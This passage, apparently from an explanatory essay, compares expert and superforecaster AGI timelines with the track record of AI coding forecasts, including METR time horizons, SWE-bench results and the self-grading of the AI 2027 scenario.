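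Experts outside this small community expect much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of them in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 2047. Together, the experts' two answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050.

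Differences in definition don't explain a gap of more than 20 years. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the definition of top-expert-dominating AI is at least as demanding. Some of the gap may be because the panel answered before METR's report. The rest is probably a disagreement about whether, and how soon, fast progress in coding and AI research will carry over to everything else.

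### The record of coding forecasts

Past forecasts offer some evidence of which steps in this chain people predict well. In 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within months. By his account that came true at Anthropic, but it was too early as a prediction about programming in general. His forecast of the consequences was much less accurate. Amodei suggested a tenfold gain in productivity, but developers at the company studied by He and colleagues only about doubled their pull requests.

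Cotra underestimated how quickly AI would improve at coding. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The model could solve 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's set that take people more than eight hours, though only four of them reliably. Cotra then raised her year-end prediction to over 100 hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached a horizon of about 40 hours, the top of her original range. One more doubling by the end of the year would take the horizon to about 80 hours.

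She had also given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026, and she kept that estimate in February. By November, AI was still far from doing so at Anthropic, as she had thought most likely.

The group behind *AI 2027* has graded its own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of filling 2027. The next table puts some of these predictions beside the other forecasts:

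| What people forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Coding: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
| Coding: 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by September |
| Consequence: OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Consequence: OpenAI's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
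| Consequence: AI speeds up progress at least 1.7 times by November 2026 | less than a 4% chance | about 1.7 times, from METR's estimates |

Predictions about coding have erred in both directions, mostly by months. The misses on SWE-bench Verified may reflect flaws in the benchmark more than the models' abilities. Both predictions were above the roughly 84% that a model could reach honestly if the tasks OpenAI found faulty were unfair.

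Time horizons were harder to grade because the original *AI 2027* graph contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trend, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published one. For real work inside companies, Naam calculates that the scenario overestimated the length of tasks agents can do reliably by a factor of more than 100. *AI 2027* had warned that there might be a large gap between METR's tasks and real ones, but its graph didn't show how large the gap might be.

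Revenue forecasts have been fairly accurate or too low. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research have swung the most. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that this speed-up was behind the scenario, mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold labour gain, combined with limited computing power, made research only about 1.2 times as fast. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

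Forecasters have predicted AI's coding skill better than that skill's effect on research, and the forecasts of superintelligence depend on that effect. Forecasters have no track record on the later steps, from automated research to systems that outperform people at everything. One part of the latest forecast will be easy to check soon, since the full model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027.
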